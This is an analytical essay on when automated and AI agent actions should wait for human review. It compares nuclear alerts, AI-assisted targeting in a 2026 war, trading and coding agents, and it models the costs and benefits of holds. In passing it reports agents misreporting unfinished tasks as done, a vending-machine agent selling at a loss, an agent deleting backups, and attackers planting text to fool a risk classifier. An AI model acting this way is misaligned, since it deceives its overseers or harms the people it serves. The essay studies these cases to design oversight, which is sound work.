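Countries rely on mobile missile launchers and submarines to survive a first strike, and AI could weaken that protection. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, worries about systems that could reliably find these launchers and submarines. If an enemy pairs such tracking with automated launch decisions, the incentive to strike first in a crisis grows further. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state planned to put AI directly into launch decisions, but he expected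 it to affect them indirectly through the intelligence systems that inform them.

The same reasoning applies to conventional forces that react to each other automatically. If each side's system takes two seconds to respond to the other's last move, the two systems could make 50 moves in the 100 seconds that the reviewer of a database deletion needed. Even if neither system malfunctioned and every move were a sensible response to the one before, the commanders could end up in a battle that neither had ordered. This argument rests mostly on logic, because there is little record of automated forces fighting each other.

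### When waiting is the bigger risk

One objection to waiting is that the commander may lose the ability to respond. An attack might kill the president, cut communications or destroy the missiles on the ground. If an enemy believed it could reliably prevent a response, waiting might even invite the attack.

Falcone and colleagues think the danger to the missiles is smaller than it was. They cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. To address the danger to the president, they favour "decide under attack", a policy that the retired admiral James Winnefeld proposed. The president could order a delayed strike as soon as a warning arrives and cancel it if the warning proves false. If the president dies or loses contact, the strike goes ahead.

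This is a cancel window, so the order takes effect unless someone cancels it. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake an attack on several warning systems at once, provoke the order and then cut communications. They reply that if no real attack is under way, other ways of reaching the forces should still work. That is probably true of most failures, but it is a lot to rely on when an adversary is cutting communications deliberately.

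Lowther and McGiffin want to go further and automate the response. Under their "dead hand" proposal, the president would meet with advisers in peacetime and choose responses to possible attacks. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack faster and remind the president of the response chosen for it. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis, the system would detect incoming weapons, match them to a chosen response and authorise the strike itself.

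By their account, presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would first face the decision during a real attack, with less than ten minutes to make it. Choosing in peacetime would allow days of thought. They also want several differently designed algorithms to agree before a finding moves forward, with a person stepping in if the algorithms disagree.

But a president can't decide in advance whether a particular alarm is real. If the satellite data are wrong, every algorithm that reads them can be wrong too. Using automatic mode only in a crisis, as Lowther and McGiffin might suggest, would not remove this risk. In the table, two agreeing sensors are right 99.9% of the time in a crisis, but that figure assumes that the sensors are independent and the estimated odds of war are about right. A spoofed attack would also most likely come during a crisis, and automatic mode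 would remove the last chance for a person to notice a false alarm. It would also conflict with several governments' pledges to keep nuclear use under human control.

The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, called Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin write that, once activated, it treated a loss of contact with the leadership as a sign that an attack had killed them. As far as outsiders can tell, it was meant partly to let Soviet leaders absorb a first strike without losing the ability to retaliate. An automatic system that waits for evidence such as lost contact relieves the pressure to decide quickly, whereas one that fires on early warning leaves no time for a person to decide.

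Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, thinks a person's last-minute check is least reliable where the stakes are highest. In his example, intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers have to decide whether the van in front of them is the one. Designers could put any dependable cues into a model, and without such cues a tired and frightened soldier is unlikely to do better than the model. He would have commanders decide in advance how many missed threats and wrongly attacked civilians they will risk, and have people in the field watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

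Santoro limits this argument to an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses", and he is probably right about that operator. The officers of 1979 and 1980 had more information because they could call the radar stations. Petrov knew something about wars that wasn't in his satellite data. A rule that no strike may follow a single sensor's alarm is also a human decision, made in advance and without time pressure, which is when Santoro wants people to exercise judgement.

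### A minute at a Patriot battery

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry the following year.

The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted the criteria. The battery sent a signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The soldiers thought a missile was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

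The board found that the crew had learned in training to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had little practice in spotting false alarms. The battery's main communications equipment hadn't arrived, which cut the crew off from the wider picture of what was in the air. The board also thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

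This is close to an ideal case for a delay, because new evidence was already on its way. But nobody could have safely required one, because waiting could have killed the soldiers if the object had really been an anti-radiation missile. They needed working radios and a narrower definition of a missile so that they could identify the object more accurately in the minute they had.

Short deadlines in military command can be dangerous even without AI. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

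### The case for tempo

Most armed forces believe that the faster side wins, so few soldiers would accept a delay just because it might prevent some errors. The best-known version of this belief is the *OODA loop* (observe, orient, decide, act) of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its enemy has finished reacting to the last change, so the enemy's decisions are always slightly out of date.

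Supporters of this view can cite examples from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. In a March video reported by DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or even days. Some of the gains were defensive. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites another commander's estimate that threat intelligence now reached aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. It's hard to see how delaying that intelligence would help a pilot.

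It is less clear whether faster attacks win wars. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. A slower campaign might have done no better, but a faster OODA loop gives an advantage only when the enemy is trying to complete one too. A missile launcher on a truck may be gone in ten minutes, but a building will still be there tomorrow, so any rush to hit it comes mostly from the attacker's own plan. That plan can be a good reason to hurry, as when surprise depends on hitting everything at once.

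### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February. Cooper called that nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Central Command used Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude model running inside it.

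An essay on targeting in War on the Rocks works out that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. The division is correct, but the answer is the average gap between strikes. It would equal the review time only if one officer, or one team, handled every target in turn after the war began. In general,

average review time = number of targets under review at once × average gap between strikes

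With 50 targets under review at once, each could get 72 minutes. With 200, each could get nearly five hours.

Much of the reviewing may also have happened earlier. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the opening attack as the result of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against those targets. Kane and Chaudhry, by contrast, write that the software generated and prioritised about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Both accounts could be partly true if the campaign combined an old list with new targets, but any target that appeared during the fighting can't have had months of review.

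The rate does show how much work proper review would take. If each target needs two hours of one person's attention, reviewing 1,000 targets a day takes about 170 people working 12-hour shifts. The same rate is also possible with only 20 such people, but each target would then get about 14 minutes.

Long planning also causes problems because information goes out of date. On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to at least 168, most of them children. Military Times reports that the building was once inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

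US military investigators have said American forces probably carried out the strike, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Press reports mention outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Nobody has publicly established what part AI played, if any. If old information was the cause, more time reviewing the same file would have helped very little, but a few minutes spent looking up the address might have been enough to catch the error.

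The Pentagon answers its critics by saying that people make the decisions. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Cooper has also said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that weapon systems with some autonomy allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify what level is appropriate.

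Witnesses at a September 2026 hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission argued that a human decision can be a formality. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that in Ukraine AI had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes, and that the person approving often lacked the time, information or standing to challenge the machine. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that this speed makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. Feldstein, who also testified, warned against blaming AI for everything, since it can also help verify intelligence.

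The commission opened the hearing with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. An American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He caught the eye of one of them, saw panic, and told his soldiers not to shoot the men, who turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

Hegseth and the witnesses are partly discussing different questions. He is saying who makes the decision, and they are asking whether that person has the means to make it well. Feldstein wants the Pentagon to check, strike by strike, whether the systems identified the intended targets. Records of when each target reached an officer, what the officer looked at, and when they approved or rejected it would show how much time officers had and how often they rejected a target.

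## Testing whether the military comparison fits an AI system

The missile alarms are a persuasive example for slowing down AI agents because officers had only minutes, and checking with the radar stations showed that the machine was wrong. But a nuclear alert is an odd decision to generalise from, because it is extremely rare, an enemy's missile sets the deadline, and it ends in one order from one person. An agent that writes code or answers email usually makes decisions with none of these features, so a delay that would help a president may do little for the agent's user.

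### Six questions and a difference in people

In a nuclear alert, the enemy's launch and the missile's flight time set the deadline, so leaders facing a missile that arrives in 30 minutes cannot take longer than that to decide. A firm whose coding agent takes a step every four seconds chose that speed, and can usually stop the agent for an hour and lose only an hour's work. The firm should therefore give its reviewers more time before it tries to make them faster.

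It also matters how often a person has to decide. An officer who sees a serious alarm once or twice in a career will give it their full attention. Someone who has to approve 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each, and will probably stop reading them properly well before the shift ends.

Another test is whether it is safe to leave things as they are during a hold. Delaying the deletion of a database keeps the data intact, but delaying a trading program that has bought shares and not yet sold them can lose money, because the share price may fall during the wait.

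One test is whether the reviewer has evidence that doesn't come from the system under review. The officers of 1979 and 1980 could ask the radar stations. A reviewer who has only the agent's summary is just comparing the agent's plan with the agent's account of it. More documents don't necessarily help, because the same system may have written them. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the Claude model inside the Maven targeting software both ranked targets and drafted the legal justification for striking them. If the system misidentifies a building, the draft a lawyer reads will contain the same mistake.

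An opponent may gain from the wait. This is a concern for security software, but not for most office software, which has no opponent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, gives the example of isolating a computer that is sending out an organisation's data. The thief can keep taking data while a person reviews the decision.

The last question is whether there is a distinct moment of decision. A president either orders a launch or doesn't, but an agent that manages someone's calendar takes hundreds of small actions, and the harm may come from their combined effect.

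The person deciding is different too. Australian military doctrine, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), gives a commander responsibility, authority and accountability. Commanders have trained for their decisions, and military justice already separates honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, as Santoro notes in his Modern War Institute essay. The person who approves an AI agent's request to delete customer data may be a junior developer with no training in overseeing agents and no legal duty to those customers. The European Union's AI Act requires trained and competent overseers only for systems it classes as high-risk, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that agents don't automatically fall into that class.

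An AI agent, unlike a missile warning, may also alter what it proposes in response to review.

### Four cases

| | Nuclear alert | AI-recommended strike | Coding agent about to delete data | Trading program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the clock? | Physics and an enemy | Often the attacker's own plan | The firm | Rival traders, in a race the firm chose to join |
| How many decisions? | One | Up to about 1,000 a day | A few deletions among thousands of steps | Up to thousands a second |
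| Is doing nothing safe? | For some minutes, if the weapons would survive an attack | Usually, if the target is a fixed building | Usually | Not with unsold shares |
| Is there independent evidence? | Yes, a second kind of sensor | It may exist without reaching the reviewer | Yes, the database itself | Yes, but too slow for a single trade |
| Does an opponent gain from a wait? | Possibly a great deal | Yes, if the target can move or shoot | Rarely | Yes |
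| Is there a distinct moment of decision? | Yes | On paper | Yes, the delete command | No |

The coding agent is probably the best candidate for a hold, even though it looks least like a war. The dangerous step is a single recognisable command, waiting usually does little harm, and the reviewer can open the database and see when someone last used it. The agent's situation only partly matches the nuclear alert, because its deadline is artificial. But a server whose disk is about to fill up may need the deletion soon, and an agent that stops halfway through moving data between systems could leave both unusable. A backup offers little reassurance if the agent can delete it too, as happened to PocketOS.

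An AI-recommended strike seems to be the closest parallel to a nuclear alert, but its deadline often isn't set by anything like a missile's flight time. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), unnamed officials who worked on the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab strike blame part of the hurry on a choice made by their own side. The administration had demanded an overwhelming air assault, which shortened the time for settling the list of targets.

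The trading program has a "yes" under opponents because when two programs find the same underpriced share, the slower one misses it. In that respect, trading is closer to war than coding is. But the firm usually loses a profit by waiting, so unlike a soldier under fire, it can decide to accept the loss.

No human reviewer could keep up with automated trades. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital made more than four million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, and lost the firm over $460 million, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Stopping such a program ends the bad trades but leaves the firm holding whatever the program has bought, so someone still has to decide what to do with those holdings. Automatic market halts suit this speed better than a person approving trades.

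### What carries over

Three lessons from the military cases still apply to AI systems, though the first one changes on the way.

False alarms remain a problem wherever the thing one is looking for is rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and that a monitoring program flags 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. Then

P(harmful | flag) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 4%

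Reviewers will see about 22 false flags for each correct one. A false missile alarm is dangerous because somebody may act on it, whereas a false flag on a coding agent wastes a minute or two. The harm from false flags builds up slowly, as reviewers learn that flags are nearly always wrong.

Independent evidence matters for an AI system in almost the same way as it did for NORAD. A second AI model that reads the same misleading description may well make the same mistake, much as two screens at NORAD could both show the same test data. Querying the live database gives better evidence and takes a few seconds.

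Deadline pressure also applies to AI systems, even when people have set the deadline themselves. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times thought that urgency had combined with gaps in the intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The full report is still unpublished, and nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Still, it seems likely that a product launch date could hurry a team of engineers in much the same way, except that a manager can move the date.

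### Harm without a moment of decision

Some agents never propose any single action big enough to be worth stopping. The philosophical paper *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles correspondence for a professor who leads a research group. It answers messages, arranges meetings and turns down requests, processing dozens of items an hour. Every refusal has a decent reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the refusals fall mostly on them. The professor considers supervising students a central part of her job and would be dismayed to learn what the agent has been doing in her name.

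The same agent sends an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who asks for it and has a good reason to read it. Once it has done this for six colleagues, the confidential work is circulating widely.

Reviewing everything, at 30 items an hour and 100 seconds each, would take the professor 50 minutes of every hour, and she might as well answer the email herself. She might also miss a pattern in the refusals. Suppose the agent declines 12 of 20 requests from students and 16 of 80 from everyone else. If she looked at any one of those 28 refusals, she would see a good reason for it and probably approve. But the agent refuses students 60% of the time and other people 20% of the time, and she can't see that difference by reviewing requests one at a time, however long each one is held.

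Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine for a month. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and the machine lost money. A person approving each sale could have caught the below-cost sales if the screen showed the cost price. The discounts would have been harder to catch, because a single discount is normal in business.

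Baum and colleagues also doubt that reviewing the overall pattern afterwards is enough, because the harm has happened by the time the pattern is visible. This is right about the manuscript, which nobody can call back, but less convincing about the students, because a professor who notices the pattern on Friday can still write to them and offer them times next week.

### Limits set in advance

Their alternative is for people to make most of the judgements before the agent starts. The agent's owner writes down what it is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when no rule applies, and when it must hand a matter back to a person. They call this document a *normative agenda*. The agent works within it, and the owner later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda accordingly.

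For the professor, the agenda might require the agent to ask before it forwards any unpublished work, and to stop and ask her once it has declined three students in a week. The second rule creates a new decision for her. If the third refusal comes on Wednesday, she gets one question that shows all three refusals together, and a hold makes sense again because she has something to review. Baum and colleagues intend advance limits to supplement live intervention in this way.

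*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a stricter version for security software that has to act before anyone can be consulted. An accountable person defines in advance an "action envelope", the actions the machine may take at full speed. Each of these must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Any other action must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it. A firm that adopts this rule accepts that some attacks will succeed because the only countermeasure fast enough to stop them was irreversible.

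Armed forces have long worked this way. Under *mission command*, which goes back to the Prussian army, a commander states the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to get there. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat autonomous machines similarly. They think the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes a kind of micromanagement that becomes less workable as machines do more on their own. Santoro's argument for settling the acceptable risks beforehand supports the same approach.

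An officer can leave a lot out of an order because subordinates have been through the same training and the officer can ask them whether they see why something matters. Baum and colleagues point out that nobody can count on either with an AI agent, so the owner has to spell out much more. Hepworth and colleagues are also cautious. For several principles of mission command, they answer "yes and no" to whether a machine can meet them.

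Advance limits can fail in at least four ways: the professor may not think to mention students, the software may turn what she wrote into something cruder, the agent may not stick to the limits, or nobody may read the records afterwards. Baum and colleagues cite tests of working agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as finished when the system showed that it wasn't. An owner who inspects only the agent's reports would miss that last failure.

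Gardhouse and colleagues raise a related problem with emergency controls. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and undoing an agent's actions works only if there is a safe state to return to. In an unfamiliar situation, both conditions may fail. This is a serious objection to some limits, but not all. A rule that stops the vending machine after it has lost $50 in a week works whether the cause is metal cubes, discounts or something nobody has thought of. The professor's rule works only if she already suspects that refusals to students are worth counting. Limits therefore seem best suited to harms people can count, such as money lost, records deleted or messages sent, and much weaker against harms the owner would recognise only on seeing them.

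The paperwork may also give an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues accept that an organisation could write an agenda, hold regular inspections and change nothing about what its agent does. They reply that their scheme at least makes this pretence easier to spot, and that the owner must answer for any harm even if she did nothing wrong. Having to explain harm afterwards may make an owner more careful, but it doesn't prevent the harm. They also say that if nobody can yet build agents that meet these requirements, organisations should put off high-risk uses until someone can. Their paper is an argument about what good oversight requires and reports no trial of it, so we don't yet know how well an agenda would work in a real office.

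### When a list replaces the decision

The nuclear comparison also doesn't fit military decisions in which commanders approve lists of targets instead of individual strikes. The officials who described the Minab investigation to the Los Angeles Times attributed the school's destruction to an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one.

Years earlier, someone had correctly classified the site as part of a military compound. In 2019 an analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a system not linked to the main target database. People looked at the building several more times without updating its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises earlier reporting. In February 2026 the old classification went into Maven along with many others, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first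 day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare target lists, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected the software to flag outdated information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

There may already have been a hold shortly before the strike. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people normally check targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, though it isn't certain that this happened at Minab. They also explained how the check could fail: reviewers who don't compare new satellite pictures with old ones have little reason to doubt an outdated label. Albergotti concludes that people were at fault and AI was not, but according to the later account from inside the investigation,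 an old human error got through partly because staff trusted the software to catch it.

Approving a list of targets is also a different decision from approving a single strike, even without AI. A commander could have good grounds for approving each target and still be nearly sure that the list contains a terrible mistake. If the commander is right about each target with probability q, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among n targets is 1 − qⁿ. With 1,000 targets and a 99% chance of being right about each, the list will contain ten mistakes on average, and almost certainly at least one. At 99.9%, there is still a 63% chance of at least one.

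Software that recommends targets makes longer target lists possible. Feldstein told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as they can. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes them from software that only processes intelligence, because people can delegate the choice of whom to strike to them, and because the way they present a recommendation can sway whoever has the final say. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports from other recent conflicts that describe officers approving a system's output in as little as 20 seconds, mostly to confirm one demographic detail about the target, although each approval was formally a separate decision.

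An attacker has the same legal duty to check each target however long the target list is. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target. The Pentagon declined to comment on the finding. American doctrine includes a procedure called target vetting for checking the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder notes that it is optional, and it isn't clear whether anyone used it before the attack on Iran.

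Here a limit set in advance could do more than a pause at the end. Commanders could bar any fixed site from a strike list until someone has compared a recent image with the one behind its original classification. A recent image alone might not be enough, since the school's painted walls and football pitch were already visible from space in 2018. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some. It could still miss a warning like the 2019 analyst's if the note is in a system not connected to Maven.

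## Choosing which actions must wait

Keeping a site off a strike list until someone has checked a new image delays one kind of action. An organisation that runs an AI agent has to decide which of all the agent's possible actions should wait, and most of what the agent does is too small or too easy to undo to be worth a person's time. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude model classify 998,481 actions that customers' agents took, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At the earlier coding agent's pace of 960 steps an hour, that share would mean about eight irreversible actions an hour. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, so an agent that writes to customers all day will have a much higher share.

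### Listing and grading the actions

The list should cover everything the agent's permissions allow, including actions its owner never expects. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call for an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, the data it touches, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For coding agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends looking for the points where proposed work would have an outside effect, such as deploying code, changing data or contacting a customer.

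Each entry on the list of actions that must wait should describe an effect, such as "confirm the deletion of an account", rather than an input such as "click". Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mouse click looks trivial but can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.

The organisation then grades each action on four things: whether anyone can undo it, how much harm a mistake could do, how soon someone would notice an error, and how much harm a delay could do. The example below uses invented grades for an agent at an online shop.

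| Action | Can someone undo it? | Loss if wrong | When would an error show? | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | Usually tiny | Rarely | A customer waits | No hold |
| Refund $40 | Sometimes | $40 | At the monthly accounts | A customer waits | No hold, but count it |
| Email every customer | No | Thousands of dollars | Within minutes | Usually small | Hold |
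| Delete a customer table | Only from a backup | $200,000 | Minutes to weeks | Usually small | Hold |
| Pause a payment that looks fraudulent | Yes | One lost sale | Within the hour | The thief gets the goods | Act now, review soon |

Whether an action is reversible in practice depends on how long an error takes to show. If deleted files can be recovered for 30 days but nobody opens them until the annual audit months later, the deletion is effectively permanent. Losses can also grow until someone notices. A pricing mistake that loses $200 an hour costs $400 if staff find it in two hours and $12,000 if it runs for a 60-hour weekend.

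Other grading schemes overlap with this one. The researchers, officials and company staff who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on AI safety priorities want human decisions to depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Those criteria cover the first two columns of grades well, but don't include a separate grade for the harm caused by waiting. Nannini and colleagues do consider that harm, and would have an agent's developers document the consequences of performing or not performing an action, including how time-sensitive it is. They also argue that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards isn't enough if the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable. Neither scheme separately grades how soon an error would show, which seems like a gap.

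Unlike the table, both schemes can treat two actions of the same type differently. The Singapore government's framework for AI agents lists unusual behaviour as a reason for human approval, alongside high stakes, irreversibility and limits the user has set. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a credit decision where the applicant's score is close to the cut-off, so an error is more likely than usual.

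### When a hold pays for itself

An action's grade can make it a candidate for a hold, but whether the hold is worthwhile also depends on how often the action goes wrong and how often reviewers notice the problem.

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful and L the loss that stopping it would avert. Without a hold, the average loss is pL per action. If reviewers have a catch rate of c, they miss a share 1 − c of the harmful actions, and the average loss falls to p(1 − c)L. The hold therefore saves pcL per action. Against that stand the reviewer's time R, the cost of delay D, and the cost W of good actions that reviewers wrongly refuse. The hold pays when

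p × c × L > R + D + W

Take the deletion of a customer table, with illustrative figures throughout. One deletion in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers catch 30% of the harmful ones, and each one they catch saves $200,000. The hold saves

0.001 × 0.3 × $200,000 = $60 per deletion

Three minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour costs $5. Suppose the delay itself costs $20. If reviewers wrongly refuse one good deletion in 50, and each wrong refusal costs $500 in rework, that adds an average of $10 per deletion. The hold then costs $35 per deletion, which is $25 less than it saves.

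The result is sensitive to the catch rate, which people tend to assume is high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate the hold saves about $27 but still costs $35. It breaks even at a catch rate of 35/200, or 17.5%. An organisation that has never measured its own catch rate doesn't know whether the hold saves it money.

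The value of p should be the chance of harm that remains after any automatic checks. If software already blocks nine in ten harmful deletions, p falls to 1 in 10,000 and the hold saves $6. It may save even less, because people may well miss the same harmful deletions that the software misses.

An average p can also obscure which actions most need a hold. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 deletions involve a table someone used in the past week, and that nine in ten harmful deletions are among those 50. Holding all 1,000 saves $60,000 and costs $35,000, a net gain of $25,000. Holding only the 50 saves $54,000 and costs $1,750, a net gain of more than $52,000. Checking whether a table was used in the past week therefore more than doubles the net gain and removes 95% of the reviews.

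DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simpler rule. The agent estimates its own chance of being right and passes the decision to a person when that chance is below

1 − (cost of review / cost of an error)

Their rule assumes that the person is always right. If a review costs $35 in total and an error costs $200,000, the agent should escalate unless it is more than 99.98% sure. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the threshold falls to 99.87%, because each review is less likely to prevent an error.

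An agent probably cannot judge its own accuracy that finely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approvals, and told each model how accurate a prediction like its own was likely to be. GPT-5-mini tended to go ahead when that accuracy was a little over 50%, while several other models still escalated more than half of the decisions at 90% accuracy. When the models had to judge their own accuracy, they were overconfident in about two-thirds of the comparisons. Further training taught one small model to apply the rule almost perfectly, but only when it was given the accuracy figure. Newer models may do better, but for now the agent's owner should probably decide which actions wait.

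AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends that fixed rules make the final classification of an action's risk. It gives another reason for not leaving this to a language model, which may read the same untrusted material as the agent. An attacker could plant text there that causes the model to classify a dangerous action as harmless.

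### Losses too big to average

The test compares averages, which is reasonable for an organisation that can absorb an occasional $200,000 loss but not for one that a single loss could bankrupt.

Suppose a firm worth $20 million runs an agent that could wipe all its records and backups, at a cost of $50 million. If each action has a one in ten million chance of doing this, the average loss per action is $5, and a hold that catches 30% of such errors saves an average of $1.50. By the test, a $35 hold is not worth its cost. But if the agent takes 100,000 such actions a year, the firm has a 1% chance of ruin each year, and few owners would accept that to save money on reviewers.

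Nobody could know that the chance of harm was one in ten million. After n actions without harm, one can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of harm is below about 3/n. After 3,000 harmless actions, that limit is one in 1,000. Supporting a claim of one in ten million would take 30 million harmless actions.

A hold doesn't solve this problem either, because with a 30% catch rate the yearly chance of ruin is still 0.7%. The firm should remove the agent's permission to take such actions, or keep a backup that the agent can't reach. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval pattern in which such actions could go on a deny list. The system blocks anything on that list, lets through anything on an allow list, and sends everything else to a person.

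### When waiting does the harm

For some actions, D is so large that no catch rate could justify a hold, because the action is meant to stop harm that is already under way.

- **Incoming munitions.** The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute. Had the object been a missile, a 100-second hold would have ended after it hit them.
- **Collision avoidance.** A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres a second. An emergency braking system that waited two seconds for the driver's consent would add 28 metres to the stopping distance.
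- **Cyber defence.** A thief copying files at one gigabit a second takes 12.5 gigabytes during a 100-second hold.
- **Emergency medicine.** An implanted defibrillator shocks a heart out of a deadly rhythm without asking anyone, because the patient may lose consciousness within seconds.

A numerical example of the test gives the same answer. Suppose security software is about to disconnect an office computer from the network. It is wrong four times in ten, and each mistake costs $200 in lost work, so even a perfect reviewer would save only $80 per alarm. If a real thief does $5,000 of damage while the software waits for review, waiting costs an average of $3,000 per alarm.

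In that case the software should disconnect the computer at once, and a person should review the decision soon afterwards and reconnect the computer if the alarm was false. When nobody can undo the action, as with firing at an aircraft, people have to set the software's limits in advance.

Claims of urgency still need checking, because almost any team can say that it can't wait. Anyone who wants an exemption from a hold should be able to say what gets worse during the wait and how fast. This is easy for stolen files and moving cars, but often hard for a software release.

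### Quick stops and slow starts

For everything else, a useful rule is to make stopping quick and starting slow, because wrongly stopping an agent usually loses some work, while wrongly starting one might lose a database. Anyone who sees trouble should therefore be able to stop the system without permission, but a restart should wait until somebody has found out what went wrong.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents in businesses, lists restarting a safety-critical industrial process among the actions that may need human approval. That fits the rule, but the list also includes permanently blocking a bank account, which is a kind of stop. If a bank blocks the wrong account, the customer may be unable to pay the rent. The bank can instead freeze the account temporarily right away and wait for a person to approve a permanent block. The freeze also needs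 a prompt review, because the harm it does grows each day.

Stopping a moving machine can also be dangerous. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may ask a remote worker to confirm before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reports that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing others to swerve around them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency crews.

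On an ordinary day, a car that waits for an answer delays its passenger by a few seconds. Waiting did much more harm that Saturday because one event made many cars request answers at the same time. An organisation that grades an action should therefore consider how much harm a hold would do on the worst day as well as on a normal one.

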